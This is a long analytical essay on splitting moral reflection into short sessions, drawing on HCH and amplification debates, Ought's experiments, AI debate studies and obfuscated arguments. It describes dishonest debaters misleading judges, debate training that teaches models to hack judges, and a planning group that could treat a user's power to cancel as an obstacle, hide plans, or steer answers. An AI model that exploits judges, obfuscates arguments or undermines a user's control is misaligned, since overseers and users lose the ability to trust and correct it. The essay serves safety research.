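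Philosophers mostly test moral ideas by how well they fit with everything else a person believes. John Rawls named this method reflective equilibrium in 1971, and it is the dominant one in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. A person starts with her considered judgments, for example that slavery is wrong, and looks for principles that fit and explain them. She then works back and forth between judgments about cases and the principles behind them, as Norman Daniels describes it in an earlier edition of the entry, revising one or the other when they conflict, until they all agree. In the wide version of the method, she looks at every plausible set of principles, "together with all relevant philosophical arguments for them".

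A group can do some of this in pieces. Take three claims about the creatures in Dai's game:

- It is wrong to hurt a creature for fun if it can feel pain.
- The creatures in the game can feel pain.
- There is nothing wrong with hurting them for fun.

Three claims can be inconsistent together even when any two of them are consistent, so deliberators who each compare only two claims will never find the problem. Forty judgments and principles form 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three, which 80,000 sessions could easily cover. But they also form 91,390 sets of four, which is too many. A computer can search for contradictions quickly if somebody states the claims precisely enough, so finding contradictions isn't the main obstacle.

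Deciding which claim to give up is harder. People usually keep the one they hold most firmly. But Carl Knight, a philosopher who writes on reflective equilibrium, argues against leaving out judgments merely because people hold them less firmly. Several weakly held judgments may together capture something important.

Splitting reflection into narrow sessions could miss the combined weight of several doubts. Suppose a person's confidence in a principle has a weight of 9, and six cases each give her a doubt about it with a weight of 2. If six deliberators each compare the principle with one doubt, all six will keep the principle. Someone who considered all the doubts together would find that they outweigh it, 12 to 9. The group could add up the doubts, but the total is right only if the doubts are independent. If all six come from the same childhood prejudice, they should count about as much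 as one, and the person most likely to notice a shared origin is someone who looks at all six together.

Philosophers already divide some of this work. One defends a principle, another publishes a counterexample, and a third tries to rescue the principle ten years later. So one person doesn't have to carry out the whole method. But each of them has usually spent years on the subject and can read the others' arguments in full.

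### Values that people learn by living through something

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices such as whether to have a child. People learn what being a parent is like by becoming one, and couldn't have learned it from descriptions. The experience may also change what they care about. A woman deciding whether to have a child therefore can't fully judge how life as a parent would feel, or how much she would come to value it.

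No fifteen-minute session can contain an experience of this kind, but participants can draw on experiences they had before it. This gives 80,000 strangers an advantage over copies of one man, because some of the strangers will be parents, some will have fought in a war, and some will have nursed a dying relative. An operator could send each of them questions relevant to their experience.

The question would still have to be detailed enough to bring the experience to mind. A widow who is asked "Is losing a companion worse than losing an income?" could answer without drawing on anything she learned from her husband's death. And no participant could draw on the experience of living for a thousand years, or as one of two copies of the same mind, because nobody has done either yet. A long reflection might still have to decide whether people should.

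A rule against life-changing experiences would protect people from corruption but also keep them from learning what only those experiences can teach. Asking people afterward whether they endorse the change doesn't distinguish corruption from learning. A new mother may approve of how she has changed, and so may a woman who has spent ten years in a strict religious order.

### A newly discovered kind of mind

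Dai's puzzle illustrates these losses together. Suppose the player has kept two years of recordings of the creatures in her game, and a group must decide what she owes them. The recordings and the questions below are invented.

| Question for one deliberator | A sensible answer | What the deliberator doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Does an animal feel pain if it avoids damage? | Not necessarily, since simple machines can avoid damage too | The creatures also tend each other's injuries |
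| If an animal leaves food beside a dead companion, is it grieving? | Perhaps, or it may just be storing food | The creature then goes without food for days |
| Is destroying something unique worse than destroying one of many copies? | Usually, yes | Each copy may be able to suffer |
| Do people owe anything to those they bring into existence? | Yes, as parents do | The player made the creatures by accident and didn't notice for a year |

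All four deliberators answer reasonably, but each would probably say more, or something different, if she knew the fact in the last column. An operator could add that fact to the question, but then somebody has to know which facts matter to which questions, and knowing that is a large part of understanding the case. Each added fact also makes the question less generic and so, by Christiano's measure, more complex and less certain to be safe.

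Anyone who watched the recordings for two years might also come to doubt the comparisons, because the creatures may not be much like animals, children or characters in a story. The right answer could depend on a concept that nobody has yet, and a deliberator with one question and fifteen minutes will use the closest concept she already knows.

A real exchange about the puzzle shows what people can do in a short time if they see enough. One reader answered Dai with a principle he took from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the worst crime is to irreversibly destroy something unique. Under this principle, the player may shut the game down only if she saves it first and might resume it, and she may delete identical copies if she needs the resources. Dai replied with a case in which one creature can read all the knowledge and experiences of another, which is in terrible pain that will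 never end. The principle implies that the first creature should keep the suffering one running because the suffering one is a unique store of knowledge, and that the pain doesn't matter. The reader answered that he hadn't meant the principle to cover every imaginable case.

Reading Dai's counterexample takes about a minute, so a time limit wouldn't have prevented the exchange, but a strict limit on what each person sees might have. A deliberator who sees only the question about copies will find the principle excellent, and whoever sees only the question about endless pain will never hear of the principle. Deciding what is left of the principle after twenty such cases would take more than fifteen minutes. Dai didn't claim to have got that far. He thought shutting the game down was probably acceptable only if the creatures' remaining lives would be more bad than good, allowing for their value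 to others, and he said he was really unsure.

### Can the group regain what it loses?

Christiano's main reply is that the group can do without particular skills if it remains universal. Just as a computer can run any program using a few simple operations, a group with enough copies might be able to do any kind of reasoning using a few simple human abilities. So he would ask whether people who had never learned French could together learn to translate it, given enough time and the right books. If they could, not knowing French would only delay them.

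Dai thought that an overseer with so little left would probably not understand people well enough. Early on, the group would lack common sense, natural language and human values, so its deliberations would be very alien. He realised this only during the discussion, because he had long pictured overseers as people who think freely for a day. Anyone who finds short sessions plausible because they imagine a sensible person with a notepad may be making the same mistake.

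He also argued that recovering a lost skill can be harder than learning it directly. AI systems learned to translate by training on pairs of sentences, without learning any linguistics. A group that has lost its intuitive sense of language has to use linguistics, working out which phrases are idioms and how their meanings combine. Christiano agreed that amplification fails if the intermediate steps are much harder to learn than the final task. Similarly, many people can tell when an apology is insincere, but a group whose members each see only a few words of it would first need a theory of sincerity.

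Mistakes are harder to correct, too. When translation software makes an error, a programmer can check whether each intermediate result makes sense, but this takes her own feel for the language, which the group has given up. And if its members lack a concept such as implicature (what a speaker suggests without stating it), they won't learn it from a customer's complaint. Christiano intended to add the complaint to a store of past experience and rely on the group's general method of learning from that store, rather than repair the chain of questions step by step. In moral reflection the group has less to learn from, because no customer reports that an answer about the creatures was wrong.

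The group could also relearn its lost skills from outside sources, such as books, recordings and people with experience. Christiano saw that this brings back some of the danger, but he hoped to keep it separate from the problem of training the system. Dai replied with his dilemma about large and small pieces, and added that it was unclear why a group with so little ability of its own would relearn these skills better than ordinary machine learning could. In moral reflection, the obvious outside sources are people who have thought about a question for years. Deliberators who hear from them only in fragments miss most of the argument, but if the experts report their conclusions instead, the result depends on people who were not protected by short sessions.

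Another possibility is a small explicit core of reasoning, a set of simple steps that people fully understand and that enough copies of a reasoner could follow to build any sophisticated thought. Christiano put the chance that amplification, if it works well, will use such a core at about 50 per cent. Otherwise he expected a messier core learned from people. He thought the core would be more like an account of how people answer philosophical questions than a list of answers.

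A participant in the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* pointed out that a narrow view during the session doesn't rule out long preparation. Researchers could spend years writing a manual for overseers and testing them with trick questions. Dai couldn't think of any training that would let people who see only small inputs model another person and reliably notice their own errors, unless it amounted to telling them to follow an algorithm. They would then be "human transistors", and a computer could do the work instead. Christiano replied that people are more flexible than a hand-written program even on small inputs, and that amplification could turn an impossibly slow algorithm into a fast system. He agreed that a small core couldn't reliably detect ambiguities at first, but hoped that this ability would improve as the group grew and learned about the world.

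Speed matters less when a reflection process has no competitors, so most of the benefit would have to come from flexibility. The preparation is also a problem, because a manual on how to think about right and wrong would contain a good deal of moral philosophy, and its writers would need long sessions and a wide view. The short sessions would protect everyone else but not these writers, who would have the most influence over the result.

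Christiano told Dai that even a successful core would leave open whether people can avoid value drift while they deliberate. He also accepted that, under his approach, moral progress might fall behind other kinds of progress because nobody has managed to automate it. He aimed for an AI system that could discuss this risk sensibly with people and act with its own limits in mind.

### Is long reflection the unsafe part?

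These losses matter only if long reflection tends to lead to good conclusions. The reader cousin_it trusted gut feelings more than reflection. If he is right, a person could reason herself out of ordinary decency over ten years of reading philosophy of mind, and a quick answer from someone new to the question would be worth more than hers.

His view supports limiting deliberators' time and memory, but it counts against narrowing what they see. A deliberator who sees only one step in the argument for killing a class of people, such as an estimate of how many others would enjoy the golden age that follows, has nothing to recoil from. Anyone who trusts gut reactions should show people the whole plan and ask for an answer straight away. It might even be best to leave out the arguments for the plan, since one sentence is enough to describe it and a persuader would rely on the arguments.

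Dai answered with several versions of his puzzle, which show how quickly people reach cases where they have no gut feeling. May the player shut down the game if she saves it but never intends to resume it? What if she can't save it, but could recreate the same creatures from a single starting number? What if other copies of the game will run elsewhere forever, or a second copy is running on the same computer? Most people probably have no gut feeling about the starting number. They will compare the case to something familiar, such as killing an animal or turning off a television, and a short session will record whichever comparison came to mind first.

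Gut reactions have also been badly wrong on familiar subjects. Many people once felt disgust at interracial marriage, and changing this took argument as well as experience. A process that always deferred to first reactions would have preserved that disgust.

Dai later suggested using intuition and explicit reasoning to check each other. This seems better than relying on either alone, though he pointed out that it isn't clear what the safe choice is when the two disagree. For the check to work, both also have to apply to the same question. If some deliberators react to fragments while others reason about sentences they haven't opened, a conflict between feeling and argument may go unnoticed.

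Intuitions can also bend to fit a theory. In an online discussion about when to trust intuitions, one participant worried that people who hold a theory for long enough will lose the independent intuitions they need to test it. He wished he could keep a copy of his old intuitions in read-only memory and consult it from time to time. Fresh deliberators could do something like this for people who have been reflecting for years, by reading their conclusion without the argument behind it and saying whether it horrifies them. Their horror would be a good reason to re-examine a plan to kill people, but much weaker evidence about whether the player may delete one of two identical games.

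## What happened when hard problems were split among people with minutes each?

In the autumn of 2018, programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in relay. Each programmer had ten minutes to read the puzzle, write notes in a shared document and add to the code before the next one took over. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

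Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran the relay to learn how far people can solve hard problems piecemeal. Ought (2018) reported that 98 people signed up and spent about 47 hours in total on 40 puzzles, making 281 attempts and solving four of the puzzles.

That sounds worse than it is. Spread evenly, 47 hours comes to about 70 minutes per puzzle, and a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Only 25 of the puzzles had five or more attempts, so many relays stopped too early. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, and Ought didn't run a controlled comparison with people who could. But one chain still failed after 41 players had spent nearly seven hours on it, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes.

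Participants spent much of their time catching up. One recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and needing the whole turn to read them. The work went best when an earlier participant had left a self-contained task that someone could do without understanding the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

The relay players had little time but could see the whole problem. In a second series of trials, Ought limited both the time each person had and how much of the problem they saw. Seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar places met online for seven one-hour sessions. They mostly answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, by splitting them into trees of subquestions. Each person usually had 90 seconds to work on one piece. Questions that take one person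 five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought's researchers still felt confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time.

Ought also drew a lesson about short sessions: "Limit bandwidth, not time". The 90-second limit made people frantic, which probably made the problems harder than they needed to be. Ought preferred to cap how much each person could read and write, for example at 400 characters. Christiano wanted to limit what each person saw as a form of protection, whereas Ought came to prefer such limits because they split up the work without rushing anyone.

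### Judges who see one step

In 2019 Ought switched participants from building answers to judging answers that other people had written. Building an answer took an enormous tree of small pieces, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a set-up in which a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who had to choose between an honest answer and a malicious one, and so on until a judge could decide without asking anything. The experts could lie about everything except what the review said and where it said it.

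Of all Ought's experiments, this one comes closest to testing a divided group against someone who wants to mislead it. Ought had not shown that the judges reliably chose the honest answer. One tree of questions ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and never produced an answer to the top-level question. Ought also did not compare these judges with judges who could read more, who would probably have done better on this task. Anyone who reads the whole review can see what its author thought, so the malicious expert had a chance only because the rules kept the judge from reading it.

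The next experiment dropped the questioning and tested written arguments. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim, true or not, with quotations or with a few subclaims backed by quotations. A second expert added quotations against the claim. Each judge looked at a single step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true. At least four judges assessed each step, and an argument passed only if every step did.

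| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 per cent. The figures in the table also make the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose how to combine the judgments, and how strict to be, after seeing the data. Two other settings they tried gave 59 and 55 per cent for the longest arguments. The difference between the last two rows is too small to show that adding subclaims helped.

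The right answer was the one given by the expert, who had read the whole review. A review is perhaps 5,000 characters long, or about four minutes of reading, so one person with the full text and a single fifteen-minute session would very likely have done better than the whole group.

The mistakes are more informative than the scores. In one setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they hadn't noticed that an important piece of evidence was missing. One of the claims was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which fits teenagers, but meant immature people in their twenties. This was clear from several remarks scattered through the review, but no short quotation could show it. In another review, a whole paragraph conveyed that a film was good, although none of its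 sentences said much about quality. Dai's worry about translating French three words at a time also applies to film reviews.

Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, even though they all saw the same few lines. Ought concluded that people who see one step at a time can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. The researchers hoped to move on to trees five levels deep and to claims about entire collections of books.

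Ought ended these experiments without reaching its goal and built Elicit, a tool that uses language models, first to help forecasters and later to help researchers find and assess papers. Ought (2023) announced that it had turned Elicit into a separate company, that most of its staff had moved there, and that it expected to do very little itself for the next few years. By then, nobody had found out whether larger trees would work better.

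### Judges who see only quotations

Debate is another way to judge a text without reading it. Two AI systems, or two people standing in for them, argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to expose what the other leaves out, so the judge might learn some of what they would otherwise miss with only a narrow view of the text.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with people in every role. The judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from a passage they hadn't read, and they chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time. When judges instead heard from a single expert, who argued for the right answer in only half of the cases, they were right 74 per cent of the time. About half of the errors with a single expert happened because the expert obscured the relevant evidence.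 In the debates, nearly half of the errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, which more skilled debaters should make less often.

This is better evidence for a narrow view than anything Ought produced, but it supports only part of the proposal, because one judge followed each debate from beginning to end instead of several people splitting up the judging.

Later trials have mostly replaced the people with language models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept human judges but used models as debaters. The judges answered correctly 88 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for people who answered without the text or a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used subjects on which people hold strong views, such as COVID-19. People judged factual claims more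 accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after talking with one, by up to about ten percentage points overall. These judges had prior convictions to overcome, as people deliberating on a moral question would, but every claim had a known answer.

Training AI systems to win debates may make their proposals more accurate but also teach them to exploit the judge. A July 2026 research update, *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, reports both effects in its title.

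### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem with debate that they couldn't fix. They ran debates between people on physics questions, with judges who knew less physics than the debaters. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but the honest one could truthfully tell the judge only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano called these "obfuscated arguments".

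A little logic shows how to make one. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, F. He picks another claim, A, which as far as either debater knows is as likely to be true as false. Then he asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

One of these must be wrong, because together they prove something false. If A is false, the first is wrong, and if A is true, the second is. Nobody knows whether A is true, so nobody knows which step is wrong. By choosing suitable further claims, he can split each step again, which gives four steps, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps and still only one mistake, equally likely to be in any of them.

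A judge who checks ten of these steps at random has a 99 per cent chance of missing the mistake. She would have to check 973 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

Suppose a different deliberator checks each of the 1,024 steps. If deliberators wrongly object to one sound step in 100, a correct argument will attract about ten objections and the obfuscated one about eleven, so nobody could tell the two apart. If three people checked each step and their errors were independent, a correct argument would attract a majority objection less than a third of the time, and the majority would nearly always object to the false step.

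That takes 3,072 sessions. By the same calculation, the 80,000 sessions that could replace one person's ten years are enough for an argument of 16,384 steps but not for one of 32,768. Each extra round lets the dishonest debater double the argument's length, which doubles the number of people needed to check it. Barnes and Christiano came to a similar conclusion. People can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to invalidate it. They thought that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

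An honest debater could instead try to convince the judge that the argument is of this suspicious type. This should sometimes work. Everyone knows that the factors of a very large number are hard to find, so someone who claims that such a number has no factors shouldn't get much credit because his opponent can't name one. But in the physics debates, the expert's suspicion might rest only on a feeling, from having solved many such problems, that this way of setting one up would get messy. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to convey that feeling to a judge. Much of the resistance to bad moral arguments probably comes from similar feelings, and a deliberator needs to see more than one step to have them.

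Barnes and Christiano expected this problem with debate to limit amplification too, because a tree that rests on subquestions that the people working on it can't answer may look just like a good one until someone unpacks all of it.

### Making the arguer find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to locate the flaw. One AI system, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. It works roughly like this:

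1. The prover splits the question into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and declares the estimator's figure for it too high or too low.
4. The two repeat this with the chosen subclaim, until they reach something simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover says whether the estimator's figure was too high or too low, earning points in proportion to the error if right and losing points if wrong.

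An obfuscated argument might have four subclaims, one of them false, with neither side knowing which. The estimator gives each a 75 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says the estimate is too low, the prover gains 25 points if the subclaim is true and loses 75 if it is false. Since three of the four are true, the average gain is zero. To do better, a dishonest prover would have to know more than the estimator about where the mistake is, and in an obfuscated argument nobody knows that.

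Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always produce figures good enough for this without needing vastly more computing power than the prover. But the bound on that computing power includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims.

The method has a price. An estimator who can defeat a bad argument by doubting many of its subclaims a little can defeat some good arguments in the same way. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with an argument that is *stable*. Suppose the chance of error in each subclaim is at most $\varepsilon$. The argument is stable with parameter $\rho$ if, however those errors are related to each other, the chance that they change the conclusion is at most

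$$\rho \cdot \varepsilon$$

An argument is sturdier when $\rho$ is smaller. The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. An argument of 1,024 steps that fails if any one of them fails has a $\rho$ of 1,024. Its conclusion can be certainly false even if each step has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of error, as happens in the obfuscated argument.

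If a true claim has only unstable arguments in its favour, the estimator can defeat them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their rules can't distinguish true from false when the argument is unstable. The method is therefore useful only when arguments are stable, but an honest estimator can beat a false argument even without stability. The guarantee for honest provers also assumes that they can answer every subclaim correctly. In July 2026 the authors corrected an error in the main theorem caused by their original definition of stability.

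These are mathematical results about ideal players, so they don't show how real people would perform. They also assume that a human judges the last, simplest subclaim correctly. For moral questions, stability would favour conclusions supported by many separate considerations over those that depend on a long chain of reasoning, which seems sensible. But the claim that a moral principle holds without exception is always fragile in this sense, because one counterexample refutes it.

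### A million steps without an error

Software agents can follow the proposal's limits far more strictly than people can. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves ($2^{20} - 1$).

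Each agent made a single move. It saw the current position, the previous move and instructions for choosing the next one, but no earlier history. For each step, fresh agents proposed moves until one move was three votes ahead of the others. The researchers threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which they took as signs that an agent had become confused. The agents completed the whole puzzle without a mistake.

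The voting explains most of this, and it is an example of reliability amplification in nearly ideal conditions. If an agent gets one move in 1,000 wrong, about 1,050 of the million or so moves would be wrong without voting. If the agents err independently, a wrong move has about a one in a billion chance of getting three votes ahead of the right one. The chance of any error over a million moves is then about one in 1,000.

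The result shows less than it might seem to, because the puzzle is well suited to this approach. Every move has one right answer, and the researchers gave the agents a rule for finding it. The puzzle comes already divided into moves, so nobody had to decide how to split it. A list of which disc is on which peg contains everything the next agent needs, so an agent that sees only its own step misses nothing relevant.

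Moral questions offer none of this. When thoughtful people give several defensible answers, voting may never put any of them three votes ahead. Ought's judges disagreed widely about single steps in arguments over what a film critic had written, which is a much easier question than what the player owes the creatures in Dai's game.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments measured whether splitting a question makes the people who answer it harder to manipulate. Ought's malicious experts and the dishonest debaters tried to mislead the judges, but every judge had a narrow view, so the results can't show whether that helped or hurt. The persuasion trials measured influence carefully, but only on people who each dealt with a whole question.

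A trial could combine the two by giving two equal-sized groups the same question and the same AI adviser. In the first group, each person would consider the whole question for fifteen minutes. In the second, each person would spend fifteen minutes on one piece, and others would combine their answers. The adviser would try to push both groups towards an answer that the researchers had picked at random. If splitting the question protects people, the adviser should move the second group's final answer less. The researchers would also need to run the trial without an adviser, to see how much worse the second group does when nobody is interfering.

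Nobody seems to have published such a trial, and one about values would be even harder to run. Researchers had an answer key for the film reviews, physics problems and Tower of Hanoi. On a question about values, they could measure how far the adviser had moved each group, but not which group had started out nearer the truth. They might have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether participants still agree with the group's answer after seeing the whole question, learning what the adviser was trying to do, and thinking about it for a month.

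## What could still go wrong if no single session were corrupted?

Even if researchers ran the missing trial and found that splitting worked perfectly, so that no adviser ever changed a deliberator's values or talked her into a bad answer, the group as a whole could still do harm. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano told Dai that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned". Everyone in it may be trying to do what the user wants while the organisation does something else. His 2018 essay gives two ways this could happen. An idea can spread because people like to pass it on, whether or not it is right, or a series of innocent steps can add up to a harmful plan.

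### Ideas that spread easily

Suppose cousin_it's tree of Hughs is working on Dai's puzzle. One Hugh, far down the tree, has to say how much memory the game uses. While working this out, he realises that the creatures might suffer for billions of years, and he adds that whoever asked the original question urgently needs to know. The Hugh above him has to combine this answer with nine dull ones, so he puts the urgent-sounding one first, and the next Hugh does the same. Every Hugh acts reasonably and nobody manipulates anyone, but the warning reaches the top while a note from another branch that the computer will wear out within forty years is lost.

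If each Hugh passes on the most striking of the ten things he reads, the final answer will contain the most striking thought out of a billion. Picking one in a billion is about 30 bits of selection, slightly more than the 27 bits Christiano felt safe with. Careful people wouldn't judge only by what is striking, but even a mild preference for it is enough to matter. If each Hugh passes on a vivid idea 60 per cent of the time and a dull one 50 per cent of the time, the vivid idea is about five times as likely to survive nine such decisions. A limit on message length would keep out long arguments but not slogans.

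The ideas that spread most will probably look ordinary. In an online discussion of HCH, one participant considered a pattern of flashing lights that makes whoever sees it pass it on. He thought it would spread badly because nothing would correct small copying errors. But people correct errors in a message that appeals to them, such as a rousing call to protect the innocent.

It isn't clear how much we can learn about these sessions from the failures of real organisations. One sceptic argued that organisations fail largely because their members want different things, which copies of one man would not. His opponent replied that people also hide evidence against their own answers out of habit, and that even people with a common goal find it hard to learn what the others know. Another participant described housemates during the Covid pandemic who trusted each other completely but spent hours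 each week negotiating what everyone could do. Most of the negotiating stopped once they agreed that anyone who took a risk would pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Deliberators would need a similarly short and honest measure of how much weight an answer deserves, but nobody has one for moral considerations.

Christiano thought that applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups as well as individuals could probably solve this, but he found the problem complicated and said the tools to analyse it were missing. Voting among groups of Hughs wouldn't help much, however, since they would all find the same ideas catchy.

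### A harmful plan made of innocent steps

In Christiano's other example, a group deciding how to help someone asks, "What does the user want?" and somebody writes a description of the user's values. The group then asks, "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions sound sensible, and everyone may answer them honestly, but the group ends up treating a guess about the user's values as a goal to pursue.

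Suppose a man asks an AI system to deal with his late father's house, and the group is 80 per cent sure that he wants to sell it. Say that selling is worth 10 points to him if the group is right and costs him 50 if it is wrong, and that asking him first costs 1 point for the bother. The deliberator who gets the second question sees only that the man wants to sell. By that standard selling at once scores 10 and asking first scores 9, so she recommends selling at once. If she knew that his wish was a guess, she would compare

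$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 50 = -2$$

for selling at once with

$$0.8 \times 10 - 1 = 7$$

for asking first, and she would ask.

In the discussion with Dai, Christiano recommended replacing the second question with one that asks what to do, given the group's best guess about the user's values. This wording lets the group consider the value of information, meaning how much it would help to learn more before acting. Dai had assumed that any description of someone's values would include doubts about them. Christiano replied that the description must also record that these are supposed to be that person's own values, because otherwise nobody would know to ask that person.

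Counting the value of information doesn't guarantee that the man stays in control. If the group were 99.9 per cent sure, selling at once would be worth 9.94 points on average and asking first only 8.99, so it wouldn't ask. A group that confident might also treat the man's power to cancel the sale as an obstacle. Christiano wants deliberators who work backwards from a goal to notice and reject steps like making sure the user can't stop them.

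Another participant suggested that the original question becomes dangerous when the group understands the user better while planning than it did while describing his values, since it could then foresee his objections and hide the plan from him. Christiano thought the question was never reliably safe, even if the group understood the user very well and didn't push the plan very far. He wanted the same care with trivial requests, so that nobody would ask for the fastest way to make the user toast without also considering its drawbacks. He expected this to require a larger tree for the same quality of work, and wasn't sure a group could keep it up throughout.

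The mistake is easier to make with a narrow view, because whoever answers the second question can't see where the description came from. In a moral reflection, one group might list what people value and another might work out which future best fits the list. If the list leaves out that people may change their minds, the best-fitting future could be one that leaves no way to revise it.

### Who writes the questions?

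A well-meaning deliberator with ordinary good sense wouldn't know that one of Christiano's two wordings is dangerous. One researcher on amplification distinguished three pictures of HCH that put the necessary knowledge in different places:

| Picture | How the work gets done | What safety depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd work | Bob takes a question from an online marketplace for small tasks, thinks briefly and uses his own judgment | Bob's good intentions and human way of thinking, and plain messages that others can check |
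| Lookup table | Alice's research team writes out 100 million questions in advance, with subquestions and simple code to combine the answers | The team's knowledge, proofs and tests |
| Manual | Bob splits up questions by following a manual that Alice's team has written and tested on people like him | The team's preparation, and how well Bob follows the manual |

The researcher thought the picture of 80,000 strangers, crowd workers with fifteen minutes each, was incomplete as an argument for safety, because a growing system of well-meaning Bobs might hand control to an unsafe process, on purpose or by accident. Christiano likewise wrote that the people in the group need to understand which kinds of planning take control away from the user. He could imagine a sufficiently paranoid person already managing this, but he mainly hoped for progress in the theory.

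A manual would also help with misunderstandings. If each message has a 5 per cent chance of changing meaning because two people use a word differently, the chance that at least one of nine messages does so is 37 per cent. Alice's team could reduce this risk with definitions and examples.

Dai objected that the lookup table and the manual lose an advantage that had made people hopeful about Christiano's approach. Because it learned from human reasoning, researchers did not need to notice and solve every important problem in advance. The researcher partly agreed. Bob can still spot a typing error that would make a lookup table fail, and Alice's team can add a thousand questions that check whether an answer makes sense. But Bob can't notice much if he sees only a few words.

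For moral questions, the team that writes the questions has great power over the result even if it never answers one. Suppose everyone agrees that the player must keep Dai's game running if, and only if, the creatures can suffer and she has duties to beings she created by accident. Three deliberators consider this:

| | Can the creatures suffer? | Does she have such duties? | Must she keep the game running? |
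|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If Alice's team has the three deliberators vote on the whole question, the player may shut the game down. If the team has them vote on its two parts separately and combines the results, she must keep it running. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. All three deliberators are consistent and sincere, but the outcome depends on which voting method the team chooses.

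### Does the group have to answer the question?

HCH produces whatever Hugh would write in response to what he reads, which may not be an answer. In an extreme example from a critic of the usual descriptions of HCH, somebody asks Hugh for the capital of France, and Hugh knows that replying "42" will save the world and any other reply will doom it. If Hugh is good, he will reply "42", and so will a faithful copy of him.

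A more realistic case is one where Hugh is asked a question whose answer isn't worth much. If he knows something a thousand times more useful, he may write that instead, or shade his answer to steer the reader towards it. The reader would have trouble telling this apart from a group that had gone wrong. Even if Hugh has never manipulated anybody, he has never had a billion copies of himself to work with. The critic compared judging him by his past to predicting what someone would do with a trillion dollars from how he behaves without it.

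The philosopher whose paper prompted this criticism replied that he wanted only a meek research team that works on whatever people ask. The critic objected that HCH is supposed to be safe because it does what a good person would do, but a meek team would have to keep working on a task that a good person would put aside. A rule that allows only answers to the question wouldn't change what Hugh wants, so he might look for a way to get his message through without breaking it.

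A defender of such schemes thought this wasn't a serious problem in practice, because developers would work closely with the people who supply the judgments, notice when something odd was happening and discuss it with them. Those people would also make few value judgments and wouldn't have to be especially wise. This is a good answer for AI training, but it doesn't carry over to moral reflection, where the whole job is making value judgments.

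A narrow view gives some protection here, since someone who sees only a question about saved processes can't tell that there is a more important one. But sometimes the best moral advice is that the question is the wrong one. If a government asked how to divide the galaxy fairly among nations, a wise adviser might reply that nobody should divide it yet. A deliberator who saw only one piece of the calculation could never give that advice.

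### Whom do the short sessions protect?

Christiano distinguished the overseers who train the AI system in his approach from the users whose wishes it then serves. He usually imagined the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as someone who visits Google's website. Short sessions and a narrow view can protect the engineer but not the visitor, who goes on living in a world that AI is changing. Developers can't replace her with a carefully trained supervisor either, because the system is there to help her get what she really wants.

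For users, Christiano suggested other measures:

- Learn more about how to deliberate well, what corrupts people's values and how to avoid it. He expected AI systems to do most of this work eventually, but thought a lot of damage could happen before then.
- Build AI systems that are better at helping people to work out what they want, so that this ability keeps up with the ability to manipulate.
- Change institutions, policies and people's surroundings. The designers of a potentially manipulative product could choose safer default settings, for example, which would matter most for people with no strong views about how their values should change.
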